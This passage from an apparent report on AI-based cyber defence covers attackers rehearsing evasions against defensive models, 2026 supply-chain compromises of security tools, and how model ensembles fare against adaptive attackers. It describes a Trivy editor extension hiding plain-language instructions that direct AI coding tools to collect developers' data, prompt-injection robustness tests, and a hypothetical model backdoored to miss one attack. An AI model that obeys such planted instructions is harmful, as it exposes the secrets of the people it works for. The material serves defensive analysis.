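These rules would make rehearsing against GPT-6 Cyber slow and expensive. An attacker would have to set up a convincing company, recruit an insider or break into an approved organisation, and would still have to avoid being noticed.

But many defenders don't use the restricted models. Ordinary customers can use GPT-6.2 Astra with its standard safeguards, so an attacker can query the same model that a security product may run on. The safeguards might block some of these queries, as Claude's safeguards did with Hugging Face's records. Restricting a model may also not prevent rehearsal if a similar model is public. Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2 shares an underlying model with the public Claude Fable 5.2, so an evasion that works on Fable might also work on Mythos, although nobody seems to have published a test of this.

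Restricted access also leaves out many legitimate defenders. Independent researchers can't apply for Daybreak Red. Blue users don't get reduced refusals on the newest GPT-6.2 models, so for work such as malware analysis they may have to choose between an older model and one that might refuse. They also can't build Daybreak into a product for their own customers, because OpenAI has a separate partner programme for that. Small organisations may have nobody who can fill in the application or use the model well.

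In September 2026, when about 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for defenders with few resources, such as water utilities and community banks. It planned to use up the money within six months, starting in the United States, so a small utility in Kenya or Peru may have to wait.

Monitoring has a downside for defenders too. Johnson reports that OpenAI angered members of Daybreak Blue by telling them it would use data from their personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Some feared they would be training a competitor. OpenAI then said that they could still opt out of training and that it would use the data only to prevent abuse. The disagreement is hard to avoid, because a provider can't spot an attacker's rehearsal without looking at what its customers send.

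### Open-weight models in late 2026

Open-weight models are only fairly small steps behind closed models at security work, which makes the choice between the two arrangements harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

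However, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was significantly worse than the newest leading models. Its overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

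Three months later, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from its training. Moonshot claims the model rivals the top American models on coding, which defenders need to review code (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The company also says it doesn't want to release weights that would push cyber capability beyond what already exists, and that open models help organisations secure their own software, including neglected older systems.

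The British and American tests mostly measure attacking skill, which may be a poor guide to how well a model recognises attacks. GAO found no widely accepted way to evaluate either ability. The better evidence for defenders comes from Echo's test, in which Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 found flaws that Mythos had missed. An AI defender also has to resist instructions that an attacker hides in the files it reads. CAISI failed to hijack GLM-5.2 with publicly available attacks of this kind, and judged it probably more robust than other open-weight models. But it withstood fewer rounds of purpose-built attacks than the closed American models did.

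Security companies already build on open-weight models. CrowdStrike (2026) introduced SafeMind, a family of security models based on Nvidia's open Nemotron models, in September. Cisco offers a small model, Foundation-Sec-8B. More than 35 companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike, have joined an alliance to develop open models and tools for defence. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are absent. Many vendors use both open and closed models, and CrowdStrike still describes the leading closed models as critical. There doesn't seem to be a public count of how many defenders rely on each open-weight model.

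SafeMind also shows that calling a defence "open-weight" can be misleading. NVIDIA says that CrowdStrike trained the defensive model further on its own threat data. An attacker can download Nemotron but not the trained version, so they would be practising on a similar model. The extra training might have removed many of Nemotron's blind spots or only a few. If a vendor instead ran Nemotron unchanged for thousands of customers, an attacker could search for a gap in private and then use it against all of them.

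### Which attackers pay more, and for how long

Many criminals never rehearse against the defender's model. They copy an old attack or try stolen passwords, so it hardly matters to them whether the model's weights are public. A small organisation that mostly faces such criminals should choose the product that catches the largest share of ordinary attacks.

The choice of model matters most against organised criminals like the operator of the malware laboratory. An unmodified open-weight model lets them search for blind spots easily and without being seen. A hosted model available to anyone with an account probably makes the search only modestly harder, unless the provider is good at spotting rehearsals. A restricted model could make it hard enough that a group looks for another victim or another way in. A privately trained version of an open-weight model could do the same, provided the training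 changes its blind spots and the vendor watches for people testing against the finished product.

Extra cost is unlikely to stop a government, which can pay for fake companies, insiders and years of preparation. The risk of discovery may matter more. If a government plans to use one evasion everywhere on the same day, it loses much of its investment if a provider notices the tests and fixes the gap first. Rehearsing privately on open weights removes that risk, so unmodified open-weight models are a particularly poor choice for power companies and other defenders who expect attacks from governments.

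The advantage of a restricted model also shrinks with time. AISI's estimate suggests that open-weight models may be about as capable within four to seven months, although they won't necessarily have the same blind spots. Such a model will be more useful to attackers for practice if its developer trained it on the restricted model's answers. If a defender uses a model with published weights, anyone can keep a copy of that version and test against it for as long as the defender uses it. The defender's protection then has to come from private changes, which work only until an attacker steals the changed version or learns enough by testing the product.

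## When the shared security tool is itself compromised or fails

An attacker who controls a security tool's updates doesn't have to get past the tool. In 2026 attackers took over a popular vulnerability scanner, a gateway for AI models and a server security product, and used them to steal passwords and keys from organisations that relied on them. These attacks didn't depend on any AI model's blind spot, so two hospitals with different defensive models could have lost their passwords on the same night if both used the same scanner.

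### Why security tools make good carriers

A security program on a web server has an unusual combination of privileges. Alum (2026) points out in *cPGuard Update Hijack* that the server's owner expects the program to run as root (with full control of the machine), contact its maker and update itself without asking. Malicious code that arrives in an update gets the same privileges.

Some security products, including the CrowdStrike sensor that runs on each customer's computer, work partly in the kernel, the core of Windows. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that this lets the sensor start early, see programs launch and files change, and block malware before it runs. But a mistake in the kernel can crash the whole computer rather than one program.

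Scanners need less control, but they often run next to valuable secrets. Developers commonly use them in a build pipeline, the automated process that tests, packages and publishes new code. The pipeline holds keys for publishing software and using cloud accounts, and a scanner may be able to read those keys even though it doesn't need them.

Other checks also tend to trust security tools. When attackers took over the server product cPGuard, their script sent the stolen files to a server belonging to cPGuard's maker. Alum notes that a firewall rule trusting the maker's servers wouldn't have flagged the transfer.

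### From a scanner to a gateway and a government

Trivy is a free program from the company Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in the project's automation on the code-hosting site GitHub in late February 2026 and stole a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it missed some, so the attackers could still get in.

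They used it on 19 March. Many pipelines run Trivy through a GitHub component and request a version of that component by its tag. A tag is a label that the publisher attaches to one copy of the code and can later move to another. The attackers moved 76 of the component's 77 tags to malicious copies, so even cautious developers who had stayed on an old version got the malicious code. The altered component stole any secrets it could find and then ran the real scan, so the results looked normal. The attackers also published a malicious version of Trivy itself.

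Aqua Security says it contained the attack about three hours after it began, but its own list of exposure times shows that one component was still available after twelve hours. On 22 March the attackers published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a site for distributing packaged software. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned that people who had downloaded affected versions between 19 and 23 March, including the one labelled "latest", might have had their keys stolen. Robert (2026), a blogger who had stopped recommending Trivy, complained that Aqua Security took thirteen days to provide a useful level of detail.

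Aqua Security found no sign of harm to its commercial product. That product uses a separate copy of Trivy that lags behind the free one, and staff review new code before adding it.

The campaign, which researchers attribute to a group called TeamPCP, soon reached other security tools. CSA Singapore's official advisory, *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026), lists four compromised components from Checkmarx, another security company. Two were code editor extensions and two ran in build pipelines. The advisory doesn't explain how the attackers compromised them.

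The LiteLLM gateway was compromised next. The company behind it says in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) that its pipeline used Trivy without pinning it to a specific version, ran every step in a shared environment and kept long-lived publishing keys there. The company believes that a malicious copy of Trivy read those keys. On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages.

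FutureSearch, an outside firm, says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it was the first to report the attack to PyPI, which blocked the malicious packages about 40 minutes after they appeared. That was fast, but NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) cites 95 million LiteLLM downloads in the previous month, an average of almost 90,000 every 40 minutes. Many of those would have been older versions or repeat downloads by the same automated systems, so the number of victims was probably much lower.

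The European Commission is the most prominent known victim of the Trivy compromise. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, has high confidence that attackers used Trivy to steal a key to one of the Commission's cloud accounts on 19 March, the day the malicious versions appeared. The Commission had received its copy through normal software updates. The key also gave the attackers management rights over other Commission accounts, but CERT-EU found no sign that they used these rights.

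The Commission's security staff received alerts on 24 March and disabled the key the next day. By then the attackers had taken about 91.7 GB of compressed data relating to websites hosted for 42 of the Commission's internal clients and at least 29 other EU bodies. The data included names, email addresses and some email content. A criminal group published it on 28 March. The websites stayed online throughout, so visitors would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

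The total damage from the campaign is uncertain. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reports that an executive at the security firm Mandiant knew of more than 1,000 affected business software environments, and that another estimate put the number of machines at about 500,000. It also describes a breach of the sports technology company Sportradar, carried out through Trivy, that exposed 328 pairs of access keys. Attackers could use keys like these to get into the systems of the company's partners, much as they had used LiteLLM's keys to reach its users.

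A different AI model wouldn't have protected the Commission, because the attack came through a conventional scanner. It wouldn't have protected LiteLLM's users either, because the malicious code ran in the gateway no matter which model they chose.

### The cPGuard update

cPGuard protects Linux web servers, mostly for hosting companies. Alum's account and Zorz (2026), in *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers*, describe how an attacker went from a free trial to its customers' servers in less than half a day.

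On the afternoon of 1 November 2026, an attacker probed the billing website of OPSSHIELD, the company that makes cPGuard. They then signed up for a trial under a false name and studied how the product communicated with the company. By 22:58 UTC the attacker could run commands on the billing and licensing server. Soon after 02:00 they used a stolen key to upload fake updates, and about 2,950 customer servers installed them over roughly the next 70 minutes.

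The fake update ran as root. It left a hidden way back into each server and copied password hashes (scrambled versions of passwords), database passwords and other secrets. The attacker also took contact details and hashed passwords for about 7,900 customers from the billing server.

OPSSHIELD's *cPGuard security advisory* (2026) says the company detected the attack within 12 hours. It's less clear how long servers kept installing the fake updates. The advisory's example log shows installations as late as 12:46 that day, hours after the 70-minute period ended, though it warns that timestamps may differ. The Hacker News' *cPGuard Update Channel Hijacked to Backdoor Linux Servers and Collect Password Hashes* (2026) reports an early estimate that the attacker had collected files from 32 servers, about 1% of those that ran the update. The other owners still have to change their passwords and keys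 because they can't be sure theirs are safe.

OPSSHIELD thinks the attack's speed reflects attackers' use of AI tools. About ten and a half hours passed between the first probe and the fake update. That is fast, but on its own it is weak evidence of AI use, because a skilled person might manage it without AI.

Using a different security product would have helped here, but changing AI models would again have made no difference. The variety of products on the market probably kept the number of victims in the thousands.

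### Two older failures

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes network management software that many US government agencies used. HSToday reports that intruders entered the company's network as early as January 2019, and that the US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. They put malicious code into the software, which went to an estimated 18,000 customers, according to GAO. NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* says customers downloaded it between March and June 2020. The government issued an emergency directive to its agencies on 13 December, according to GAO, about nine months after the first downloads.

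SolarWinds later estimated that the attackers had actually broken into fewer than 100 customers, according to TechTarget. A spy agency has good reason to be selective, since each extra victim raises the risk of discovery. The number of customers who receive a malicious update can therefore be a poor measure of the damage, though all of them have to investigate.

CrowdStrike's failure in July 2024 was caused by its own update, not an attack. The company regularly sends its sensors new rules for spotting suspicious behaviour. One type of rule could check 21 pieces of data, but the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier rules of this type accepted anything in the 21st place, so the sensor never tried to read it. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value there, so the sensor tried to read data that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

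CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines, with serious disruption at hospitals and airlines. Withdrawing the update couldn't repair computers that had already crashed, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *The biggest-ever global outage* describes how IT staff had to go to each machine in person. Ten days later, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online.

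CrowdStrike's sensor contains AI models, but the company says the faulty rule was separate from them. Better models would not have prevented the crash.

| Incident | Reach | Time to detection | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | About 18,000 customers received the code; attackers broke into fewer than 100 | About nine months | SolarWinds was still revising its account in May 2021 |
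| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million computers | Withdrawn after 78 minutes | About 99% of sensors online after ten days |
| Trivy, 2026 | More than 1,000 business software environments in the wider campaign | About three hours | Safe versions listed the next day, but attackers returned on 22 March |
| European Commission, 2026 | 71 or more website clients | Five days | Key disabled a day later; stolen data published |
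| LiteLLM, 2026 | Unknown | About 40 minutes | New clean version after six days |
| cPGuard, 2026 | About 2,950 servers | Within 12 hours | Clean update within about a day; owners must replace their own secrets |

How quickly people detected a bad update depended partly on what it did. Nobody could overlook millions of crashed computers, while the SolarWinds intruders deliberately stayed hidden for months. Recovery also varied, since CrowdStrike's customers could resume work once IT staff had repaired their machines by hand, but the Commission can't get its data back.

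### Variety between organisations and within one

These incidents support part of the case against monoculture, because the potential damage grows with the number of organisations that share a product. But using several products inside one organisation can make this kind of attack more likely to succeed.

Suppose five security products each have an independent 1% chance per year that an attacker takes over their updates. If 10,000 organisations all use the same product, there is a 1% chance that all of them are exposed in a given year. If each product has 2,000 users instead, the expected number of exposed organisations is still 100 per year, but all 10,000 are extremely unlikely to be exposed at once. If every organisation runs all five products with full privileges, the chance that all 10,000 are exposed rises to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%.

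Running several detectors on the same file can catch more attacks, as the earlier ensemble examples showed, but each detector that can read secrets or change files also gives an attacker another way in. A developer who ran both Trivy and Checkmarx's tools in March 2026, so that one would catch what the other missed, could have installed two malicious components in the same week.

An ensemble of AI models can avoid most of this problem. A small program on the hospital's computers could send a suspicious file to three hosted models and act on their answers. The models' developers would see the file, but they wouldn't need access to the hospital's machines. The hospital would still depend on the small program and on any gateway that connects it to the models.

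### What AI adds

A shared gateway can undo much of the benefit of using several models. The malicious versions of LiteLLM searched the machine for access keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, so one theft could expose a company's accounts with several AI providers. An intruder who controlled the gateway could also change a model's answer from "malicious" to "harmless" before the company received it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes only the theft of secrets, but a future attacker might prefer to disable a defender without being noticed.

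Open-weight models create a similar risk because defenders have to download the model as a file. A defender who always installs the newest copy depends on the site that hosts it, just as Trivy's users depended on GitHub and Docker Hub. The file could also be harder to check. Investigators compared Trivy's altered code with the original and worked out what each line did, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights in the same way. In principle, an attacker could train a model to miss one kind of attack and behave normally otherwise. The attackers in these incidents changed ordinary code, not model weights, so the incidents do not demonstrate this danger.

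If the file did contain such a change, a second model from another developer could catch what the first missed. But it wouldn't help if someone had hidden ordinary malware in the software that loads the model, since the malware could steal secrets before either model produced an answer.

AI agents can also carry out an attacker's instructions using the permissions the agents already have. Aviatrix (2026) reports that in late February somebody published two versions of a Trivy extension for code editors that contained hidden, plain-language instructions for developers' AI coding tools to collect data. The attacker didn't have to write a program to find and copy files, because the coding tools could already read them. Aviatrix is a security vendor summarising another site's report, so this is weaker evidence than Aqua Security's timeline.

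The choice of model might have mattered here, since some models resisted hidden instructions much better than others in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. An agent that can't open the files where a developer keeps passwords would be safer still, whichever model it uses.

Defenders who use hosted models also depend on the provider, which can have an outage or withdraw access. A service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and every product that depends on it loses its model at the same time. If a second provider were equally reliable and failed independently, both would be down together for only about half a minute a year. They may not fail independently, though, if both run in the same cloud or a defender reaches them through one gateway.

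A security product also needs a rule for what to do when its model doesn't respond. Blocking every email until the model returns may cause a hospital to miss urgent messages, but letting them all through leaves many hospitals poorly protected during the outage. Providers usually announce outages publicly, so attackers would know when to attack. A simpler local detector could screen email until the model returns, as GAO's advice on fallbacks suggests.

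Losing access to AI models has already affected security work. Hosted models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigation, and export controls cut off access to the cybersecurity model that depthfirst describes. An outage may end in hours, but customers can't predict when a government will lift export controls.

A different model is a good remedy for both problems, as it was for Hugging Face. But a second hosted model from an American provider might not be enough, since several providers' safeguards could block the same records and one government's export rules could apply to all of those providers. That favours a backup model that runs on the defender's own machines, even if it is somewhat weaker.

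### Safeguards for updates

Aqua Security had the simplest opportunity to prevent the attacks of 19 March, which was to replace every exposed credential on 1 March. The attackers would then probably have had to break in again. Replacing every credential is dull and easy to get wrong, because a large project may have keys in places that nobody remembers.

Trivy's users could have protected themselves by requesting its component by cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents that changes if the contents change. Their pipelines would then have kept getting the clean copy after the attackers moved the tags. LiteLLM says that customers who used its official Docker package were similarly protected because the package fixed the versions of the components it relied on.

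Staying on a fixed version of a tool also blocks repairs, and the case for uniform protection depends partly on a supplier being able to close a gap for everyone within hours. CERT-EU recommends both pinning pipeline components to exact copies and keeping tools up to date. That is sensible, but somebody has to review each new version and decide when to adopt it.

A waiting period can do some of that automatically. LiteLLM plans to wait before it adopts new versions of the packages it uses. A one-day delay would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM packages and CrowdStrike's faulty rule, and probably the cPGuard update and most of the Trivy releases. It wouldn't have stopped SolarWinds, where the malicious code went unnoticed for months. Waiting also works less well if everyone does it, because people often discover problems by installing the update. And a detection rule for an attack that is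 already spreading may be of little use a day later.

CrowdStrike responded to the crash by sending each new rule to a small group first, watching for problems and then expanding to larger groups. Before the crash, customers could choose to run an older version of the sensor, but that choice didn't cover these rapid updates. Customers can now decide when and where to install the updates. If the faulty rule had gone first to 1% of the machines that crashed, and CrowdStrike had stopped there, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

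Releasing updates in stages is less reliable against an attacker than against a faulty update. A crash shows up within minutes, but a script that copies passwords may pass through every stage before anyone notices. An attacker who controls the update system may also be able to skip the early stages. The sensor on the customer's computer could enforce the delay between stages, provided the attacker can't turn it off with the same stolen key.

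Fewer privileges would have limited the damage in several cases. A scanner has to read code, but it doesn't need the keys used to publish the product. LiteLLM is moving its tests, security scans and publishing into separate environments and replacing long-lived keys with temporary ones. The Commission's key could have been limited to the resources its pipeline needed. It's harder to restrict products such as cPGuard and CrowdStrike, because removing malware often requires broad control of a machine. CrowdStrike says that it moves functions out of the kernel as Windows allows it, but that much work remains.

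Signed builds help when an attacker can upload software but can't produce the developer's signature. The developer signs a release with a private key, and the customer's computer checks the signature before installing the release. LiteLLM has begun signing its Docker packages so that customers can detect a release uploaded with stolen credentials. Signing could also have stopped the fake cPGuard updates if the servers had required a valid signature and OPSSHIELD had kept the signing key somewhere the attacker couldn't reach.

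A signature shows only who approved the software. The SolarWinds intruders had access to the company's development environment, where an attacker can change a program before anyone signs it. CrowdStrike issued its faulty rule itself, so a valid signature would have made no difference. A second team could catch a change made before signing by building the program separately from the same source code and comparing the results, as long as the attacker hasn't changed the source code too.

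These safeguards are easier to apply to downloaded models than to hosted ones. A hospital can record the hash of an open-weight model, test a new version on old cases and keep the previous copy. With a hosted model, it has to trust the provider to introduce changes gradually and keep older versions available. A security vendor can reduce this dependence by testing each new model, and each change to its own prompts, on a small group of customers before rolling it out to everyone.

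## Whether deliberate variation holds up against an attacker who adapts

Deliberate variation helps only if different versions of a defence have different gaps. Computer scientists tested a similar assumption forty years ago, using programs that people had written separately to do the same job. An attacker who knows about the variation and adapts to it is a harder test than theirs.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

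N-version programming is a way to make critical software more reliable. Several teams write the software independently, all the versions run at once, and the system accepts the majority's answer. Airbus used a two-version form in the A310's wing-flap controls. The expected gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently, an assumption Knight and Leveson tested in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

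Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

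The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126. Eight programs failed at once on two inputs.

About half of the mistakes involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The shared mistakes involved programs from both universities, so attending the same one didn't explain the overlap.

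### Why separate programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already offered an explanation, which is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on input x. If someone picks two of these programs at random, the chance that both fail on a random input is:

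E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first part is the value expected under independence. The second part, the variance, is zero only if every input is equally hard. Ghanem's formula for builders and testers works the same way.

Suppose 1% of inputs defeat half of all programs and the other 99% defeat none, so that the average program fails on 0.5% of inputs:

- Independence predicts that two programs both fail on 0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025% of inputs.
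- They actually both fail on 1% × 50% × 50% = 0.25% of inputs, a hundred times as many.

This assumes that inputs arrive at random. An attacker who can recognise the hard inputs will send only those, and both programs will fail on a quarter of them.

Eckhardt and Lee also showed that majority voting can make failure more likely. If 60% of programs fail on some input, a single program picked at random has a 60% chance of failing on it, but a majority of three has a 65% chance and a majority of five has a 68% chance. Adding AI models to a majority vote would also make it worse at stopping the attacks that most models miss. If any one model can block a file, adding models still helps, since an attack that 60% of models miss has only about an 8% chance of getting past all five. Neither rule helps against an attack that every model misses.

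Even when voting helps, it can help much less than it would if the versions of a program failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, the average version failed twice in 10,000 runs. Getting below one failure in a billion runs took 17 versions, but five would have been enough if their failures had been independent.

### The dispute over the experiment

Supporters of N-version programming, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, criticized the experiment for years. They objected that students had written the programs without a strict development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the task was too small to allow much variety. They also said that their own, more disciplined experiment had produced very few identical mistakes.

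Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, lower than any rate published from the UCLA experiments. The 200 tests were only a final check after the students had tested their own programs. The critics' task was also small, and its 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for variety. Most importantly, the critics had counted identical mistakes rather than simultaneous failures, although different mistakes can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested another set of programs for simultaneous failures and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

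The reply is convincing about independence, but it can't show how much failures overlap in other kinds of software. Knight and Leveson acknowledged this from the start, and they never claimed that N-version programming doesn't work. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk), a later paper co-written by one of the critics, still called the correlation of faults a debatable topic.

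### The same test with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They asked 23 models to write the interceptor program in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

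Using a different company's coding tool often didn't change the mistake. Ron and colleagues compared 158 pairs of faulty programs written with different tools, and in 87 pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes smaller.

Majority voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program total. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173.

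Using one of the 27 programs that never failed, which included all 11 written with OpenAI's Codex, would have worked even better than voting. But a buyer might not know which programs those were, because all 48 had passed the 200 tests. Voting protects against an unlucky choice, but it protects less against an attacker, who needs only one input that causes a failure, and some groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

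### Combining models to find flaws

Writing a program differs from judging whether someone else's code is safe. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection*, trained five fairly small open-weight models for that second job and combined them using three standard methods:

- **Bagging** trains several copies of one model on different random samples of the data and lets them vote.
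- **Boosting** trains copies one after another, with each concentrating on the examples that earlier copies got wrong.
- **Stacking** trains an additional model to combine the verdicts of several different models.

Ensembles generally beat single models. But on datasets where flawed code was much rarer than safe code, as it is in real software, only boosting helped. This may be because boosting is the only one of the three ensemble methods that deliberately trains later copies on what earlier ones missed. It also needs only one underlying model, which is encouraging for vendors that want to make different versions of the best model.

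Zibaeirad and Vieira (2025), in *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities*, had ten open-weight models judge known flaws in the Linux kernel and the repaired versions of the same code. They report that the ensemble was 10–12% more accurate than the average single model. Their detailed results, for an ensemble that called code vulnerable only if at least 70% of the models did, look less impressive:

| | Flawed code caught | Repaired code accepted | Total correct |
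|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 179 | 136 | 315 |
| Average single model | 204 | 102 | 306 |
| Gemma2-27b | 146 | 174 | 320 |
| Llama3-8b | 286 | 17 | 303 |

The ensemble raised fewer false alarms than the average model but missed more flaws, and its total was only about 3% higher than the average model's. Gemma2-27b alone did slightly better. When Zibaeirad and Vieira told the models which flaw to look for, the ensemble's total was 292, below the average model's 301. The 10–12% gain presumably comes from other thresholds.

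A lower threshold would catch more flaws, but flagging code whenever any one model does wouldn't work with this group. Llama3-8b flagged nearly all the code as vulnerable, including the repaired code, so the ensemble would have done the same. A vendor has to remove or retune such a model before letting a single model's flag decide the result.

The models in both studies are far weaker than those defenders use in late 2026, so the results are better evidence about how voting rules behave than about how much a current product would gain.

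### Why the average model is a poor comparison

Comparing an ensemble with the average model makes the ensemble look better than it is, because a buyer doesn't have to choose a model at random. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The average model scored about 0.746 and a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905 alone.

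Adding bad models can make an ensemble's gain look larger when it is measured against the models' average score. If 14 good models agree on an answer, a bad fifteenth won't change the vote, but it will lower that average.

The vote did worse than the best model because the models tended to make the same mistakes. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that reliability has to come from better models or from giving models authoritative sources, rather than from consensus. This conclusion is a little too strong, since they tested only a simple vote that weighted all models equally. A security vendor with a good set of past attacks could give better models more weight.

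At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Each question had four options, so if 15 models all guessed at random, at least one would be right about 98.7% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the models collectively know the answers.

Under the any-one rule, a defender can use some of the knowledge that a majority vote wastes, at the cost of more false alarms.

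For ordinary attacks, an ensemble should be compared with the best single model on the same budget. Accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to how well either would hold up against an attacker who adapts. Suppose the best model catches more ordinary attacks than an ensemble, but an evasion costs $1 million to develop against the model and $3 million against the ensemble. A hospital that expects a determined attacker might reasonably choose the ensemble. None of these ensemble studies measured the cost of evasion, because none had anyone trying to evade the models.

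### Working out which defence is running

In the late 2010s, researchers broke many of the early randomized and combined defences for image-recognition models by tailoring their attacks to each defence.

An attacker may also be able to work out which version of a defence is running. Sengupta and Chowdhary used response times to narrow 27 cloud configurations to as few as three. They also tested a simpler service that switched between four versions of Python. One version took about 0.38 milliseconds longer to respond than the others, so an observer in the same cloud region could tell it apart from the other three, which looked alike.

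In the larger system, the differences between Python versions disappeared because every request also spent about 8 milliseconds waiting for a database. A vendor therefore has to measure the finished product, rather than count versions, to tell how well variation stays hidden.

Adding random delays doesn't help for long, because an attacker can average many response times. Averaging n of them reduces the noise by a factor of √n. If individual times typically vary by 1.3 milliseconds, the average of 500 is accurate to about 0.06 milliseconds, which is easily enough to detect the slow version of Python.

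Changing the configuration more often limits how many measurements the attacker can collect of each one. At ten requests a second, the attacker can collect 36,000 measurements of a configuration that stays in place for an hour, but only 100 of one that changes after ten seconds. The attacker's average is accurate to about 0.13 milliseconds with 100 measurements, compared with 0.007 milliseconds with 36,000.

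An AI vendor could also hold every verdict until a fixed time had passed, so that fast and slow models looked the same. Customers would then always wait as long as the slowest model takes. The attacker might also use other signals, such as the length or wording of an explanation. In a simulation by Sengupta and Chowdhary, 87% of configurations looked alike to an attacker who could observe one signal, but only 13% did when the attacker could observe two.

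The observers in these tests never tried to break in using what they learned, so the results show that an attacker can identify a configuration, but not how much that helps. Knowing the configuration would probably help most against per-deployment variation, where each version stays in use for a long time. That kind of variation therefore has to work even if the attacker knows which version a hospital has.

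### What theory says about shared errors

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask in *Monoculture Robust Learning* whether one set of training data can yield several models that rarely all fail on the same input. Their answer depends on why the models fail.

Training involves random choices, such as a model's starting values. If a model misses an attack because of an unlucky choice, training it again with new random choices may fix the problem. Let q be the chance that one trained model gets a particular input wrong, which has to be below one half. Let ρ limit how often the verdict would change if the model had a fresh set of training data but made the same random choices. The chance that all k models trained on the same data get the input wrong is then at most:

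(2q + √ρ)^k

This limit holds for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible training sets. For example, if q is 10% and ρ is 1%, then for at least 90% of training sets, the chance that three models all fail is at most 2.7%, and the chance that five all fail is at most 0.24%.

If the data contain no example of the attack, more training runs may not help. For example, if an attack appears in one of every 10,000 training examples on average, a set of 10,000 has a 37% chance of not including it, and every model trained on that set may then miss it. Reducing the chance of leaving it out to 1% takes about 46,000 examples, however many models the vendor trains.

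Sharing a foundation model gives products another shared cause of failure. Suppose 10% of the foundation models that developers might train would never recognise the trick, and the rest always would. Three products that adapt the same foundation model have a 10% chance of all missing it. If each product had its own independently trained foundation model, the chance would be 0.1%. The leading companies' models aren't fully independent, so with a mix of them the chance would probably fall between those two figures.

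A vendor can fix misses that come from bad luck by varying a model's settings. This probably won't fix true blind spots, which need new data, a different model or a check that doesn't depend on the model.

Cohen and colleagues also discuss training two models, each on a different half of the training data. In some settings, this makes a joint failure less likely than using two copies of a model trained on all the data, though each model may be less accurate. A vendor that rents a foundation model can't split the original training data this way, but it could split the private examples it uses to adapt the model.

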